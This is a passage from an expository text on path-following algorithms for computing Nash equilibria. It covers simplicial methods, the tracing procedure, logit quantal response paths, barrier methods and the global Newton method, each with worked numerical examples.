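At each moment the algorithm keeps a set B of strategies that are best responses under the interpolated payoffs. All other strategies have probability zero, so the search takes place on the part of the strategy space that uses only B. Let x₁, x₂, … be the corners of the current simplex and Gₖ(xⱼ) the payoff of pure strategy k at corner xⱼ. The unknowns are a weight λⱼ ≥ 0 for each corner, a shortfall μₖ ≥ 0 for each strategy outside B, and a best payoff βᵢ for each player i. They satisfy

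Σⱼ λⱼ = 1,

Σⱼ λⱼGₖ(xⱼ) + μₖ = βᵢ for every strategy k of every player i,

with μₖ = 0 for the strategies in B. The weights determine the current point, Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ. If the game has M pure strategies in total, there are M + 1 equations and M + 2 unknowns. Without ties the solutions form a line segment, and the algorithm moves along it until a weight or a shortfall reaches zero.

- **A weight reaches zero.** The point has arrived at the facet opposite that corner. The simplex on the other side has one new corner, and the algorithm pivots that corner's payoffs into the system.
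- **A shortfall reaches zero.** Another strategy has become a best response and joins B. The current simplex is now a facet of a simplex with one more dimension, and the algorithm again pivots in the payoffs of the new corner.
- **The point reaches a facet on which some strategy in B has probability zero.** That strategy leaves B, the search loses a dimension, and the algorithm pivots in the strategy's shortfall.
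- **The point reaches a facet at t = 1.** The algorithm stops, and the weights give the approximate equilibrium.

Each pivot therefore brings in either a corner or a shortfall, and it requires only the current system and the payoffs at one new point.

The algorithm must stop, by the door-in, door-out argument. There are finitely many facets, and each facet on the path has exactly two neighbours on the path, except the starting point and any facet at t = 1. Herings and van den Elzen also show that the path cannot return to t = 0, because payoffs there do not depend on the current profile and their tie-breaking rule accepts only one starting point, in which each player uses the highest-numbered best response to the prior. With the lexicographic rule for later ties, the proof covers every game, prior and triangulation.

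### Thirteen facets in a two-by-two game

Herings and van den Elzen demonstrate the algorithm on the original two-player game, with the prior ((1/2, 1/2), (3/4, 1/4)) and the grid of 27 points. Against this prior, Top and Bottom both earn 7/4, while Left earns 3 and Right earns 2. The tie-breaking rule selects Bottom, so the path starts at (Bottom, Left).

The first step would raise t, but Top is better than Bottom against Left, so Top's shortfall reaches zero at once and Top joins B. With t still at 0, the row player's mix moves from p = 0 to p = 1. Bottom now has probability zero, so it leaves B and its shortfall enters the system. Then t rises to 1/3, where Right becomes as good as Left. With t fixed there, q falls to 2/3, where the interpolated payoffs of Top and Bottom are equal. On the exact path, q would stop at 3/4.

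From there both players mix. The exact path has q = 3/4 and p = (1 + 3t)/(6t). The simplicial path zigzags around it:

| t | p, simplicial | p, exact | q, simplicial | q, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 5/6 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| 8/9 | 2/3 | 11/16 | 7/9 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

At t = 2/3 two weights reach zero together, and the lexicographic rule determines which corner to drop. The algorithm generates 13 facets and calculates payoffs at 12 of the 27 grid points. Even on this coarse grid, every probability stays within 1/12 of the exact path. The final answer is exactly the equilibrium because, with only two players, each player's payoffs at t = 1 are linear in the opponent's mix and interpolation introduces no error. With three players, an error would normally remain.

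### What a fine mesh guarantees

The mesh size of a triangulation is the largest difference in any coordinate between two points of the same simplex, which is 1/2 in the example. The interpolated payoffs approach the true ones as the mesh size shrinks, and Herings and van den Elzen use this to bound the error of the result.

If the mesh is so fine that no strategy's payoff varies by more than ε/2 within any simplex, the interpolated payoffs are within ε/2 of the true ones. Every strategy that a player uses is optimal under the interpolated payoffs. Its true payoff may be up to ε/2 lower than the interpolated one, and that of another of the player's strategies may be up to ε/2 higher, so no other strategy can be better by more than ε. The result is therefore a well-supported ε-equilibrium. One can calculate a sufficient mesh size in advance from ε, the payoffs and the prior.

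But an epsilon-equilibrium need not be close to an exact equilibrium. Suppose the row player earns 0.001 from Top and 0 from Bottom, whatever the column player does. The column player earns 1 at (Top, Left), 100 at (Bottom, Right), and 0 elsewhere. The only equilibrium is (Top, Left). But at (Bottom, Right) the row player can gain only 0.001 by switching and the column player can gain nothing, so this is a well-supported epsilon-equilibrium for ε = 0.001. Both players always use a strategy that they never use in the exact equilibrium, and the column player's payoff is 100 times its equilibrium value.

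Because payoffs vary continuously with the players' strategy probabilities, no player can gain much by deviating from a profile that is close enough to an equilibrium.

Herings and van den Elzen also prove that if exactly one path leads from the prior to an equilibrium, as is the case for almost all games, the simplicial path converges to that path as the mesh size goes to zero, and its end converges to the equilibrium. The proof is by contradiction, from a sequence of ever finer triangulations, so it does not give a mesh size that guarantees a given distance from the equilibrium. A user can compute best responses to check how much any player could gain by deviating from a given profile, but has no comparably simple test of how far the profile is from the nearest equilibrium.

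### Refining the grid

A finer mesh improves accuracy, but the path then passes through more simplices because each one is smaller. Many simplicial programs therefore start with a coarse grid and use the result as the starting point for a finer one, so that they cover most of the distance in large steps. In 1972, Curtis Eaves avoided separate restarts by using a triangulation that becomes steadily finer as the path moves along an additional dimension. Herings and van den Elzen's algorithm is meant to follow the whole path from the prior, so it cannot resume from its last result and needs a new run from t = 0 for each finer grid.

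The game theory software Gambit uses repeated refinement in its routine *gambit-simpdiv*, which by default doubles the fineness of the grid each time. In *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, Turocy (2016) ran it on a game with three players, two strategies each and nine equilibria, the most isolated equilibria a game of this size can have. Five random starting profiles all led to the same pure equilibrium. In one run, the second player started with probability 3/16 on the strategy they ended up playing with probability 1. Turocy warns that the equilibrium found depends on the starting point but may be arbitrarily far from it. Restarting from random profiles is therefore not a reliable way to find the other equilibria.

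The full grid is usually far too large to search. If a player has ten strategies and probabilities are in tenths, the grid contains (19 choose 9) = 92,378 mixed strategies for that player, the number of ways to distribute ten units among ten strategies. Three such players have about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ profiles. With probabilities in hundredths, each player has about 4.3 × 10¹² grid points and there are about 8 × 10³⁷ profiles.

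A simplicial algorithm calculates the corners of this grid only as its path reaches them, so it never stores the whole grid, and the path normally passes through a tiny fraction of it. In Herings and van den Elzen's method, with three players and ten strategies each, a simplex of full dimension has 29 corners and the linear system has 31 equations. Each new corner requires the payoffs of 30 pure strategies, each of which is a sum over the 100 combinations of the two opponents' strategies.

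The number of simplices on the path has no comparably small upper bound, and on some problems any such search takes exponentially many steps. In their 1996 survey *Computation of Equilibria in Finite Games*, McKelvey and McLennan suggested that for large problems one may prefer faster methods that are not certain to converge.

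## Smooth paths from a prior belief or from random play

A simplicial method replaces each curved piece of the path with short straight segments. But the payoffs in a normal-form game are polynomials in the players' probabilities, so the curve has a tangent wherever the supports stay the same. If the path has no kinks, a program can follow the curve itself by stepping along the tangent and then correcting back onto the curve. Such a path can start from a prior belief about how everyone will play or from uniformly random play.

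### The linear tracing procedure

Harsanyi's linear tracing procedure, which Herings and van den Elzen's simplicial algorithm follows approximately, takes its starting payoffs from the game itself. At stage t, a strategy's payoff is t times its payoff against the current profile plus (1 − t) times its payoff against a prior shared by all players. Harsanyi meant this to model how rational players come to expect a particular equilibrium. They begin with the prior, notice that the others' best responses differ from it, and gradually give more weight to those responses.

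With three or more players, the belief at an intermediate stage can be correlated. Suppose a player has two opponents, who both play their first strategy under the prior and their second under the current profile. The player then puts probability t on both playing their second strategy, 1 − t on both playing their first, and zero on any other combination. No pair of independent mixed strategies produces this belief.

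In the running game, let the prior be (1/2, 1/2) for each player. Against it, Top earns 1.5 and Bottom 2.5, while Left earns 3 and Right 2. The path therefore starts at Bottom against Left. At stage t, Top earns 1.5 + 0.5t and Bottom earns 2.5 − 1.5t, so nothing changes until they become equal at t = 1/2. With t fixed there, the row player's probability p of Top rises from 0 to 5/6, where Right becomes as good as Left. From then on both players mix, with

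p = (3t + 1)/(6t) and q = (2t + 1)/(4t),

where q is the probability of Left. At t = 3/4 these are 13/18 and 5/6, and at t = 1 they are 2/3 and 3/4, the equilibrium.

If a program only increased t, p would jump from 0 to 5/6. The path itself has no gap, because it includes the whole segment at t = 1/2. In some games t even falls for a while, as in an example in Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book on equilibrium selection. The path still leads to an equilibrium, but it is then hard to interpret as players steadily abandoning their prior.

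### Removing the kinks

The path above has two kinks. At the first, t stops and p begins to move. At the second, t starts again and q begins to fall. At each kink, a strategy with probability zero and a positive shortfall becomes a best response and starts to gain probability, so a different set of equations applies.

A program could follow each smooth piece and switch equations at the kinks, but every combination of supports has its own equations. The running game has 9 combinations, while a game with three players with ten strategies each has 1,023³, or about 1.07 billion. A path normally passes through few of them, but it can return to the same one several times.

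Herings and Peeters (2001), in *A differentiable homotopy to compute Nash equilibria of n-person games*, avoid the switching with a change of variables. They give each pure strategy k one number αₖ, which may be positive or negative, and set

probability xₖ = max(0, αₖ)² and shortfall rₖ = max(0, −αₖ)².

At least one of the two is always zero, and neither can be negative, so the conditions that caused the switching hold automatically. The remaining conditions are all equations. For each strategy, the payoff at stage t plus the shortfall equals the player's best payoff, and for each player, the probabilities sum to one. With M strategies in total and n players, this gives M + n equations in M + n + 1 unknowns, which are the M numbers αₖ, the n best payoffs and t. The solutions therefore normally form a curve, and the same equations apply along all of it.

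The squares are needed because the slope of max(0, α) jumps from 0 to 1 at α = 0, whereas the slope of its square, 2·max(0, α), changes continuously. In the running game, let α belong to Top. Before the first kink, Top's shortfall is 1 − 2t, so t = (1 − α²)/2 and p = 0. After it, t = 1/2 and p = α². At α = 0, t and p both have zero slope in α from either side, so the path is smooth even though t and p turn a corner there. Herings and Peeters show that at every kink, all variables except α have zero slope.

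### One arc from start to target

Herings and Peeters prove that for almost all games and priors, the solutions of this system form finitely many smooth arcs and loops. Exactly one arc begins at t = 0, and it ends at t = 1. Every other arc has both ends at t = 1, so it joins two other equilibria of the game. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero and that the result still holds after small changes to the payoffs or the prior.

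The proof extends the earlier count of equations and unknowns. At a kink, one strategy has both probability zero and shortfall zero, which adds an equation, so kinks are isolated points. If two strategies did this at the same point, there would be more equations than unknowns, and a small change in the payoffs would remove the coincidence. Except in such cases, exactly two pieces meet at each kink, and the door-in, door-out argument applies to curves as well as straight segments. The prior in the thirteen-facet example was one of the exceptions, because Top and Bottom tied against it at t = 0.

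A coordination game that Herings and Peeters take from Harsanyi and Selten shows both kinds of arc:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

The game has two pure equilibria, Top against Left and Bottom against Right, and a mixed one with p = 4/5 and q = 1/3. Let the prior be (1/2, 1/2) for the row player and (2/3, 1/3) for the column player. The path starts at Top against Right. At t = 1/2 the row player moves from Top to Bottom, and the path runs straight to the equilibrium at Bottom and Right. The other two equilibria lie on a separate arc, which a program that starts from the prior never reaches. From Top against Left at t = 1, this arc goes back to t = 3/5, where q falls from 1 to 1/9, and then forward to the mixed equilibrium at t = 1.

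Herings and Peeters followed the path with Hompack, a Fortran package for smooth homotopies, on five random games of each size, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a uniform prior. Two-player games with ten strategies per player took 5.7 seconds on average, and five-player games with four strategies per player took 519 seconds. The five-player games needed about 2.5 times as many evaluations of the equations (824 against 334), but each evaluation took more than 30 times as long. Times also varied widely between games of the same size. The path is a straight line when the best responses to the prior are already an equilibrium, but it can be long and winding when the equilibrium uses none of those strategies.

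### From random play to equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, suppose that players choose better strategies more often than worse ones but make mistakes. Each payoff carries a random error, and players choose whatever looks best to them. In a quantal response equilibrium, the resulting choice probabilities are consistent with one another. If the errors follow an extreme-value distribution, the probability of strategy k takes the logit form

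xₖ = exp(λuₖ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ),

where uₖ is its expected payoff against the other players' equally imperfect play, and the sum runs over all the player's strategies. The parameter λ measures precision. At λ = 0, payoffs have no influence and every strategy is equally likely. As λ grows, a strategy that earns d less than another becomes less likely by a factor of exp(−λd). Any limit of these profiles as λ goes to infinity therefore uses only best responses, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. In almost all games, a unique path leads from uniform play to one particular equilibrium.

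In the running game the conditions are p/(1 − p) = exp(λ(4q − 3)) and q/(1 − q) = exp(λ(4 − 6p)). Some points on the path are:

| λ | p (Top) | q (Left) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.453 | 0.655 |
| 1.10 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.561 | 0.781 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.776 |
| 10 | 0.647 | 0.765 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.752 |

At first p falls, because Bottom is better than Top against random play. Left is also better than Right, so q rises, and once it passes 3/4 (at λ = ln 3) Top becomes the better row. p then climbs towards 2/3, while q peaks and falls back towards 3/4. For large λ, p is about ln 3/(6λ) below 2/3 and q is about ln 2/(4λ) above 3/4, so multiplying λ by ten gives roughly one more correct decimal place.

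Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, showed how to trace this path numerically. Bland and Turocy (2024) explain in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that the unknowns are the logarithms of the probabilities. The difference between the logarithms for two strategies is λ times the difference between their payoffs. If the payoffs were fixed, a tangent step would predict the ratios between probabilities exactly, and the correction would only have to rescale the probabilities to sum to one. But the payoffs change as the opponents adapt, so each step must be short enough that the current rate of change remains a good approximation.

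The path can turn back in λ, so the method measures progress along the curve rather than by λ. The path is also infinitely long, because λ has no upper limit, so a method with a fixed step would never finish. Turocy's method lengthens its steps when corrections are easy. One can also replace λ by λ/(1 + λ), which stays below 1. Turocy named this the "Texas" parameterization. Gambit's logit program follows Turocy's method and stops when the most any player could gain by deviating is a small enough fraction of the game's payoff range.

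Because every strategy has positive probability at any finite λ, each expected payoff is a sum over all combinations of the opponents' strategies. With three players and ten strategies each, that is 100 combinations per strategy, compared with four on a tracing path where each player uses two strategies. Bland and Turocy report that calculating payoffs and their derivatives takes the overwhelming majority of the running time. Two-player games need much less computation because the derivatives do not change along the path. The same is true of two-bidder auctions in which each bidder knows only their own value for the object. Bland and Turocy traced the path for such an auction, with 50 possible values per bidder and 100 possible bids per value, in about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer.

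### Which equilibrium the path selects

Both paths pick out one equilibrium in almost every game, and economists have used them as theories of which equilibrium people should expect. In the coordination game, the tracing procedure started from the prior used above ends at Bottom and Right. If the prior gives Top probability 9/10 instead of 1/2, the column player's best response is Left, and Top against Left is an equilibrium from the start and remains one until t = 1. A prior that equals a strict equilibrium (one in which every player would lose by deviating) always leads to that equilibrium, so using the procedure to select an equilibrium requires a separate argument for the prior.

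Herings and Peeters measured this dependence by solving random games from five random priors each. They found an average of 2.0 different equilibria per game with two players and ten strategies, and 4.8, close to the maximum of five, with four players and six strategies. McLennan estimates that games of the latter size have about 2,037 equilibria on average, so even five different equilibria are a tiny sample. Because of a result that Goldberg and colleagues proved, finding the particular equilibrium that a tracing path selects is also believed to be harder in the worst case than finding an arbitrary one.

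The logit path needs no prior because it starts from uniform play. But uniform play depends on how the game lists its strategies. In the coordination game, the logit path leads to Bottom and Right. If the table lists Top five times, the row player starts with total probability 5/6 on Top, Left is better than Right for the column player from the start, and the path leads to Top and Left. A uniform prior in the tracing procedure has the same weakness.

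A more common objection concerns the units of payoff. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant leaves that player's preferences unchanged. It also leaves the tracing procedure unchanged, since both parts of the player's payoff at stage t scale by the same factor. The logit path is unchanged if all players' payoffs are multiplied by the same constant, because, as Bland and Turocy show, the same profiles then occur at λ divided by that constant.

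Rescaling only one player's payoffs, however, may change the selected equilibrium. In the coordination game with its original payoffs, the logit path passes through p = 1/2 and q = 1/3 at λ = 0.46, after which Bottom is the better row and the path goes to Bottom and Right. If the row player's payoffs are multiplied by ten, the row player responds to incentives at a much smaller λ, while the column player is still choosing almost at random. Top is better than Bottom against random play, so p rises quickly and reaches 4/5 at λ = 0.28. Left then becomes the better column, and the path ends at Top and Left. Herings and Peeters list this dependence on utility scale as a drawback of the logit path in their survey.

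Turocy's result that the logit path selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games cannot hold for every choice of payoff units. Risk dominance, a criterion from Harsanyi and Selten, compares the products of the players' losses from deviating alone. Those losses are 2 and 1 at Top and Left, and 1 and 4 at Bottom and Right, so the second equilibrium is risk-dominant. With the original payoffs, the logit path leads to that equilibrium. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten multiplies both products by ten, so the same equilibrium remains risk-dominant, but the logit path then leads to a different one.

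One can defend the logit rule as a description of behaviour. If payoffs are sums of money, a player may well be more careful when the stakes are ten times higher, and a prediction should reflect that. This defence depends on the assumptions about errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that quantal response equilibrium can fit any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game, even under strong restrictions on the errors, so testing it requires further assumptions, such as the logit form with one common λ. Multiplying the row player's payoffs by ten has the same effect as making that player's errors ten times smaller, so a different assumption about who makes larger mistakes can lead to a different equilibrium. Someone who wants only some equilibrium of the game can ignore these assumptions.

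### Logarithmic barriers

Harsanyi and Selten also used a smooth version of the tracing procedure, which adds a small logarithmic term to the payoffs, for the exceptional games in which the linear procedure does not determine a single path. Recent algorithms use a similar term, mainly for numerical reasons. Hou (2026), in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*, describes a line of work that runs from Herings and Peeters through a smooth reformulation by Chen and Dang to interior-point methods, which Hou credits with better stability, convergence and speed.

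In the simplest version for a normal-form game, each player maximizes expected payoff plus τ·Σ log xₖ, where τ is a positive number that shrinks to zero. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as a probability approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier that keeps every probability positive. At the maximum, uₖ + τ/xₖ has the same value v for every strategy, or

xₖ(v − uₖ) = τ.

This is the complementarity condition of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, except that the product equals τ instead of zero. Neither factor can be zero while τ is positive, so no strategy enters or leaves a support, and the path has no kinks that a change of variables would have to remove.

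When τ is very large, play is almost uniform. In the running game, the path passes through p = 1/2 and q = 3/4 at τ = 3/8, as the logit path does at λ = ln 3, and by τ = 0.01 it has reached p = 0.662 and q = 0.754. The condition also bounds the error. Summing it over a player's m strategies shows that the player's expected payoff is exactly mτ below v. Every strategy earns less than v, so the player can gain less than mτ by deviating.

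The logit path has a comparable bound of ln m/λ, since logit play maximizes expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of the mixed strategy. But it gives bad strategies much smaller probabilities than a barrier path does. Suppose a player has two strategies, one of which earns 1 less than the other. At λ = 100 the logit bound is 0.007, and the worse strategy has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A barrier with the same bound gives it a probability of about 0.0035. Barrier methods can therefore work directly with probabilities, while the logit path needs their logarithms.

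In games with ties, a barrier path may not end at a perfect equilibrium. Suppose the column player earns 1 from Left and 0 from Right, whatever the row player does. Top and Bottom earn the row player the same against Left, but Top earns 1 more against Right. Any chance of Right makes Top strictly better, so the row player never uses Bottom in a perfect equilibrium. On the barrier path, Right has a probability of about τ, so Top's advantage shrinks as fast as the barrier, and the row player's probability of Top tends to 0.618 instead of 1. On the logit path the advantage shrinks even faster, and the limit is 1/2. The tracing procedure with a uniform prior ends at Top, because the prior keeps some weight on Right until t = 1.

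Newer constructions combine a barrier with conditions that exclude such results. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) uses minimum probabilities alongside the barrier and follows a path to a perfect equilibrium. Its auxiliary functions join straight pieces with quadratic ones so that their slopes never jump, which is also why Herings and Peeters used squares. *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2026) does the same for proper equilibria, in which mistakes that lose more payoff must be much less likely than those that lose less. Its path has a unique starting point, and the proof introduces a small vector of perturbations. For almost every choice of that vector, the path is smooth all the way to its limit. Herings and Peeters' theorem covers almost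 every game but may fail for a game with exact payoff ties. With a random perturbation, the exceptions are particular vectors rather than particular games, so the user can draw another vector if one fails.

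## The graph of all equilibria and the global Newton method

The tracing procedure and the logit path need separate proofs that their equilibria form a curve. In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proved a theorem that covers the equilibria of all games of a given size. *A global Newton method to compute Nash equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2003) turns this theorem into an algorithm that can follow a path from almost any set of bonuses and often finds several equilibria in one run.

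### The equilibrium graph

Once the players and their pure strategies are fixed, a game is a list of payoffs, which is a point in a space with one dimension per payoff. A two-player game with two strategies per player has eight payoffs, so these games form an eight-dimensional space. The equilibrium graph is the set of all pairs (G, σ) where σ is a Nash equilibrium of the game G.

The smallest case has a single player who chooses between A and B. Let d be the payoff of A minus the payoff of B. The player chooses A if d is positive, B if it is negative, and any mixture if it is zero. Let p be the probability of A. The pairs (d, p) form a step made of a half-line at p = 0, a vertical segment at d = 0 and a half-line at p = 1. Mapping each pair to d + 2p − 1 straightens the step into the real line. The value is at most −1 on the first half-line, runs from −1 to 1 on the segment, and is at least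 1 on the second half-line. Every real number occurs exactly once, so it determines both d and p.

Kohlberg and Mertens's structure theorem extends this to any finite game. It states that the equilibrium graph is homeomorphic to the space of games, meaning that a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse connects the two. The graph therefore has no tears, edges or branches, but it can fold, so several of its points can lie above the same game.

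The graph has such a fold above the coordination game in which both players earn 2 at (A, A), 1 at (B, B) and 0 otherwise. Three points of the graph lie above this game because it has three equilibria: (A, A), (B, B), and a mixed one in which each player chooses A with probability 1/3.

### The map and its inverse

The map splits the payoffs of each pure strategy a into their average gₐ, taken over all combinations of the opponents' pure strategies, and the remainders after subtracting gₐ. In the coordination game, A has an average of 1 and remainders of +1 against A and −1 against B. B has an average of 1/2 and remainders of −1/2 against A and +1/2 against B. Changing gₐ while keeping the remainders fixed has the same effect as giving the player a bonus for playing a.

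Let Vₐ(σ) be the expected payoff of pure strategy a when the other players follow σ, and let σₐ be the probability of a. The map keeps all the remainders and replaces each average gₐ by

wₐ = σₐ + Vₐ(σ).

To go back, one first recovers the strategies from w by a projection R, which takes each player's part of w to the nearest mixed strategy. R subtracts the same number v from all the player's entries and sets negative results to zero, with v such that the entries then sum to 1. The remainders determine the expected remainder of each strategy a against σ = R(w), and subtracting this and σₐ from wₐ gives gₐ.

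The procedure works because σ is an equilibrium exactly when σ = R(σ + V(σ)). Suppose σ is an equilibrium and v is a player's best payoff. Subtracting v from σₐ + Vₐ leaves σₐ for every strategy the player uses. For an unused strategy it leaves Vₐ − v, which is at most zero, so R sets it to zero. Conversely, if σ = R(σ + V(σ)), all the strategies a player uses earn the same payoff and no other strategy earns more, so σ is an equilibrium. Blum, Shelton and Koller (2006), in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, attribute this characterization to Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti.

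Each entry of w − v is thus a probability if positive and the negative of a shortfall if negative. Herings and Peeters's variable α plays the same two roles, but they square it to remove the kinks.

In the coordination game, each player's part of w is (3, 0) at (A, A), (0, 2) at (B, B) and (1, 4/3) at the mixed equilibrium. At the mixed equilibrium, v = 2/3 and R gives the equilibrium mix (1/3, 2/3). The expected remainders against this mix are −1/3 for A and 1/6 for B. Subtracting the mix and these remainders from w gives averages of 1 − 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 for A and 4/3 − 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2 for B, as in the original game.

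For fixed remainders, w stays within a fixed distance of g however large the payoffs become, because probabilities and expected remainders are bounded. The graph can still fold at large payoffs, since adding the same constant to all of a player's payoffs changes no equilibrium. But if each player has one strategy whose bonus exceeds that player's other bonuses by a wide enough margin, the game has only one equilibrium.

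Solan and Solan (2019), in *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that the graph of logit equilibria is a smooth manifold that uniformly approximates the Nash graph. In the one-player case, the logit graph has an S-shaped curve in place of the step. Predtetchinski (2009) extended the structure theorem to games with continuous strategies, provided each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy.

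### From the theorem to an algorithm

Govindan and Wilson choose a vector b with one bonus for each pure strategy and follow the equilibria of the games in which each strategy a earns an extra λbₐ. Here λ measures the size of the bonuses, not the precision of play as in the logit model. Bonuses change only the averages, so the games lie on a straight line in the space of games. Their equilibria are the solutions of

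w = R(w) + V(R(w)) + λb.

With M pure strategies in total, there are M equations and M + 1 unknowns, which are λ and the M entries of w. If every player has a single strategy with the highest bonus, then for large λ each player plays that strategy whatever the others do. The algorithm starts there and reduces λ. Each time λ passes through zero, R(w) is an equilibrium of the original game.

To find the direction of travel, differentiate the equation along the path. Let J be the Jacobian, or matrix of first derivatives, of w − R(w) − V(R(w)). If DR and DV are the Jacobians of R and V, then

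J = I − (I + DV)·DR,

and the rates of change must satisfy J·w′ = λ′b. One solution is

w′ = −adj(J)·b and λ′ = −det(J).

The adjoint adj(J) is a matrix built from determinants of J with one row and one column removed, and its product with J is det(J) times the identity matrix. It exists even when J has no inverse. At the start, all players use pure strategies, and small changes in w do not alter R(w). DR is therefore zero and J is the identity matrix, whose determinant is 1, so λ′ = −1 and the bonuses shrink.

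The formula also explains the algorithm's name. To solve w − R(w) − V(R(w)) = 0, the ordinary Newton method replaces the left side with its linear approximation and moves towards that approximation's zero. On the path the left side equals λb, so the Newton direction is −λJ⁻¹b. Multiplying it by det(J)/λ gives the path's direction, −adj(J)·b, so the two directions agree while λ and det(J) are positive. Where J has no inverse, the Newton direction is undefined, but the adjoint normally still provides a direction. When det(J) turns negative, the path moves opposite to the Newton direction and λ rises. Stephen Smale proposed this modification, the global Newton method, for general systems of equations in 1976.

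### Support cells and turns

R is linear wherever the supports stay the same. If a player uses s strategies, raising the entry of w for one of them by a small amount h raises that strategy's probability by (1 − 1/s)h and lowers the probability of each of the other used strategies by h/s. Small changes to the entries for unused strategies have no effect. Blum and colleagues call each region of w with constant supports a support cell. Within a cell, the path is a smooth curve that satisfies polynomial equations. At a boundary, DR jumps and the path may have a kink, so the program has to stop exactly there, recalculate the Jacobian and continue into the next cell.

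With two players, the entries of DV are payoffs from the original table, so J and its determinant are constant within a cell. The path crosses each cell in a straight line, and λ can change direction only at a boundary. With three or more players, DV depends on the current probabilities, so the determinant can change sign inside a cell, and λ then changes direction there too.

With many players, calculating DV takes the most computation. Its entry for two strategies of different players is the first player's expected payoff when the two players use those strategies and everyone else follows σ. With n players and d strategies each, filling the matrix requires adding up about n(n − 1)dⁿ payoffs, each weighted by a probability. That is 6,000 payoffs for three players with ten strategies each and 30 million for six. The matrix operations at each step take time proportional to the cube of the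 total number of strategies, or about 216,000 operations for six players with ten strategies each, up to a constant factor.

Blum and colleagues avoid most of this computation in games where each player's payoff depends on only a few others. If each payoff depends on at most f players, including the player who receives it, the work grows with dᶠ instead of dⁿ. Govindan and Wilson proved a version of the structure theorem for game trees, and in a 2009 paper they extended the method to stochastic games, in which play moves between states.

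### A path through three equilibria

In the coordination game, suppose player 1 gets a bonus of λ for choosing B and player 2 gets a bonus of 2λ. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose A. Player 1 prefers A when 3q − 1 − λ is positive, and player 2 prefers A when 3p − 1 − 2λ is positive. If λ is greater than 1, player 2 always chooses B and player 1's best response is B, so (B, B) is the only equilibrium.

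At (B, B), player 1's part of w is (0, 2 + λ) and player 2's is (0, 2 + 2λ). With two strategies, R gives a pure strategy when the two entries differ by at least 1. As λ decreases, the difference falls to 1 at λ = −1/2 for player 2, before it would at λ = −1 for player 1. The path has already crossed λ = 0 by then, so (B, B) is the first equilibrium found.

| λ | p | q | det(J) |
|---|---|---|---|
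| falls to −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| stays at −1/2 | 0 | rises from 0 to 1/6 | 0 |
| rises from −1/2 to 1 | (1 + 2λ)/3 | (1 + λ)/3 | −9/4 |
| stays at 1 | 1 | rises from 2/3 to 1 | 0 |
| falls without limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When only player 2 mixes, J contains a two-by-two block with 1/2 in every position, so its determinant is zero and λ cannot move. Player 2's probability of A rises until player 1 becomes indifferent too. From then on both mix, and with the entries of w in the order A and B for player 1, then A and B for player 2, the rows of J are

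(1/2, 1/2, −1, 1)

(1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −1/2)

(−1, 1, 1/2, 1/2)

(1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

Their determinant is −9/4, so λ rises, passing through zero at the mixed equilibrium p = q = 1/3 and continuing to λ = 1, where player 1 plays A with certainty. Player 2 then shifts entirely to A as well, the determinant is 1 again, and λ falls. It crosses zero for the third time at (A, A), which remains the equilibrium for all lower values of λ.

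A user who wants a single equilibrium can stop at the first crossing. In this example the first equilibrium found is (B, B), because the bonuses favour B, although both players earn more at (A, A). The user can make any pure equilibrium the first one found by putting each player's highest bonus on their equilibrium strategy, because then no positive λ gives any player a reason to deviate.

The players' bonuses differ because, if both were λ, two strategies would enter the supports at the same point, λ = −1. Govindan and Wilson prove that the set of bonus vectors with such coincidences has measure zero, so a program that draws b at random will avoid them with probability one.

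### Why the number found is odd

For almost every b, the solutions form curves without endpoints or branches, so the path that starts at large positive λ cannot stop. It cannot stay at moderate values of λ forever, because there are finitely many cells and each contains finitely many pieces of curve. It also cannot return to large positive λ, where the only equilibrium is the one it started from. It must therefore continue to large negative λ, where each player uses the strategy with the lowest bonus. The path crosses λ = 0 an odd number of times, apart from exceptional cases in which it touches zero without crossing.

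λ alternately falls and rises at successive crossings, so det(J) is alternately positive and negative. In the coordination game the signs are +, − and +, which are the Shapley indices of the three equilibria.

### Lemke–Howson as a bonus on one strategy

When there are two players and only one strategy has a bonus, the altered games are the same as those in the shrinking-bonus interpretation of the Lemke–Howson algorithm. The strategy with the bonus is the label that may be missing.

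Since the path is straight within each cell, the program can jump from boundary to boundary, and each jump is one Lemke–Howson pivot.

The global Newton method can continue past the equilibrium at which Lemke–Howson stops. In the coordination game, it finds all three equilibria in a single run when only player 1 receives a bonus λ for playing A. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play A. Lemke–Howson stops at (A, A), when λ first reaches 0. The global Newton method continues to negative λ, where the bonus becomes a penalty, and at λ = −2 player 1 is indifferent between A and B. There p falls from 1 to 1/3, where player 2 becomes indifferent. Then q falls from 1 to 0 while λ rises from −2 to 1, and the path passes through the mixed equilibrium at λ = 0. At λ = 1, p falls from 1/3 to 0, after which λ decreases and reaches 0 again at the third equilibrium, (B, B).

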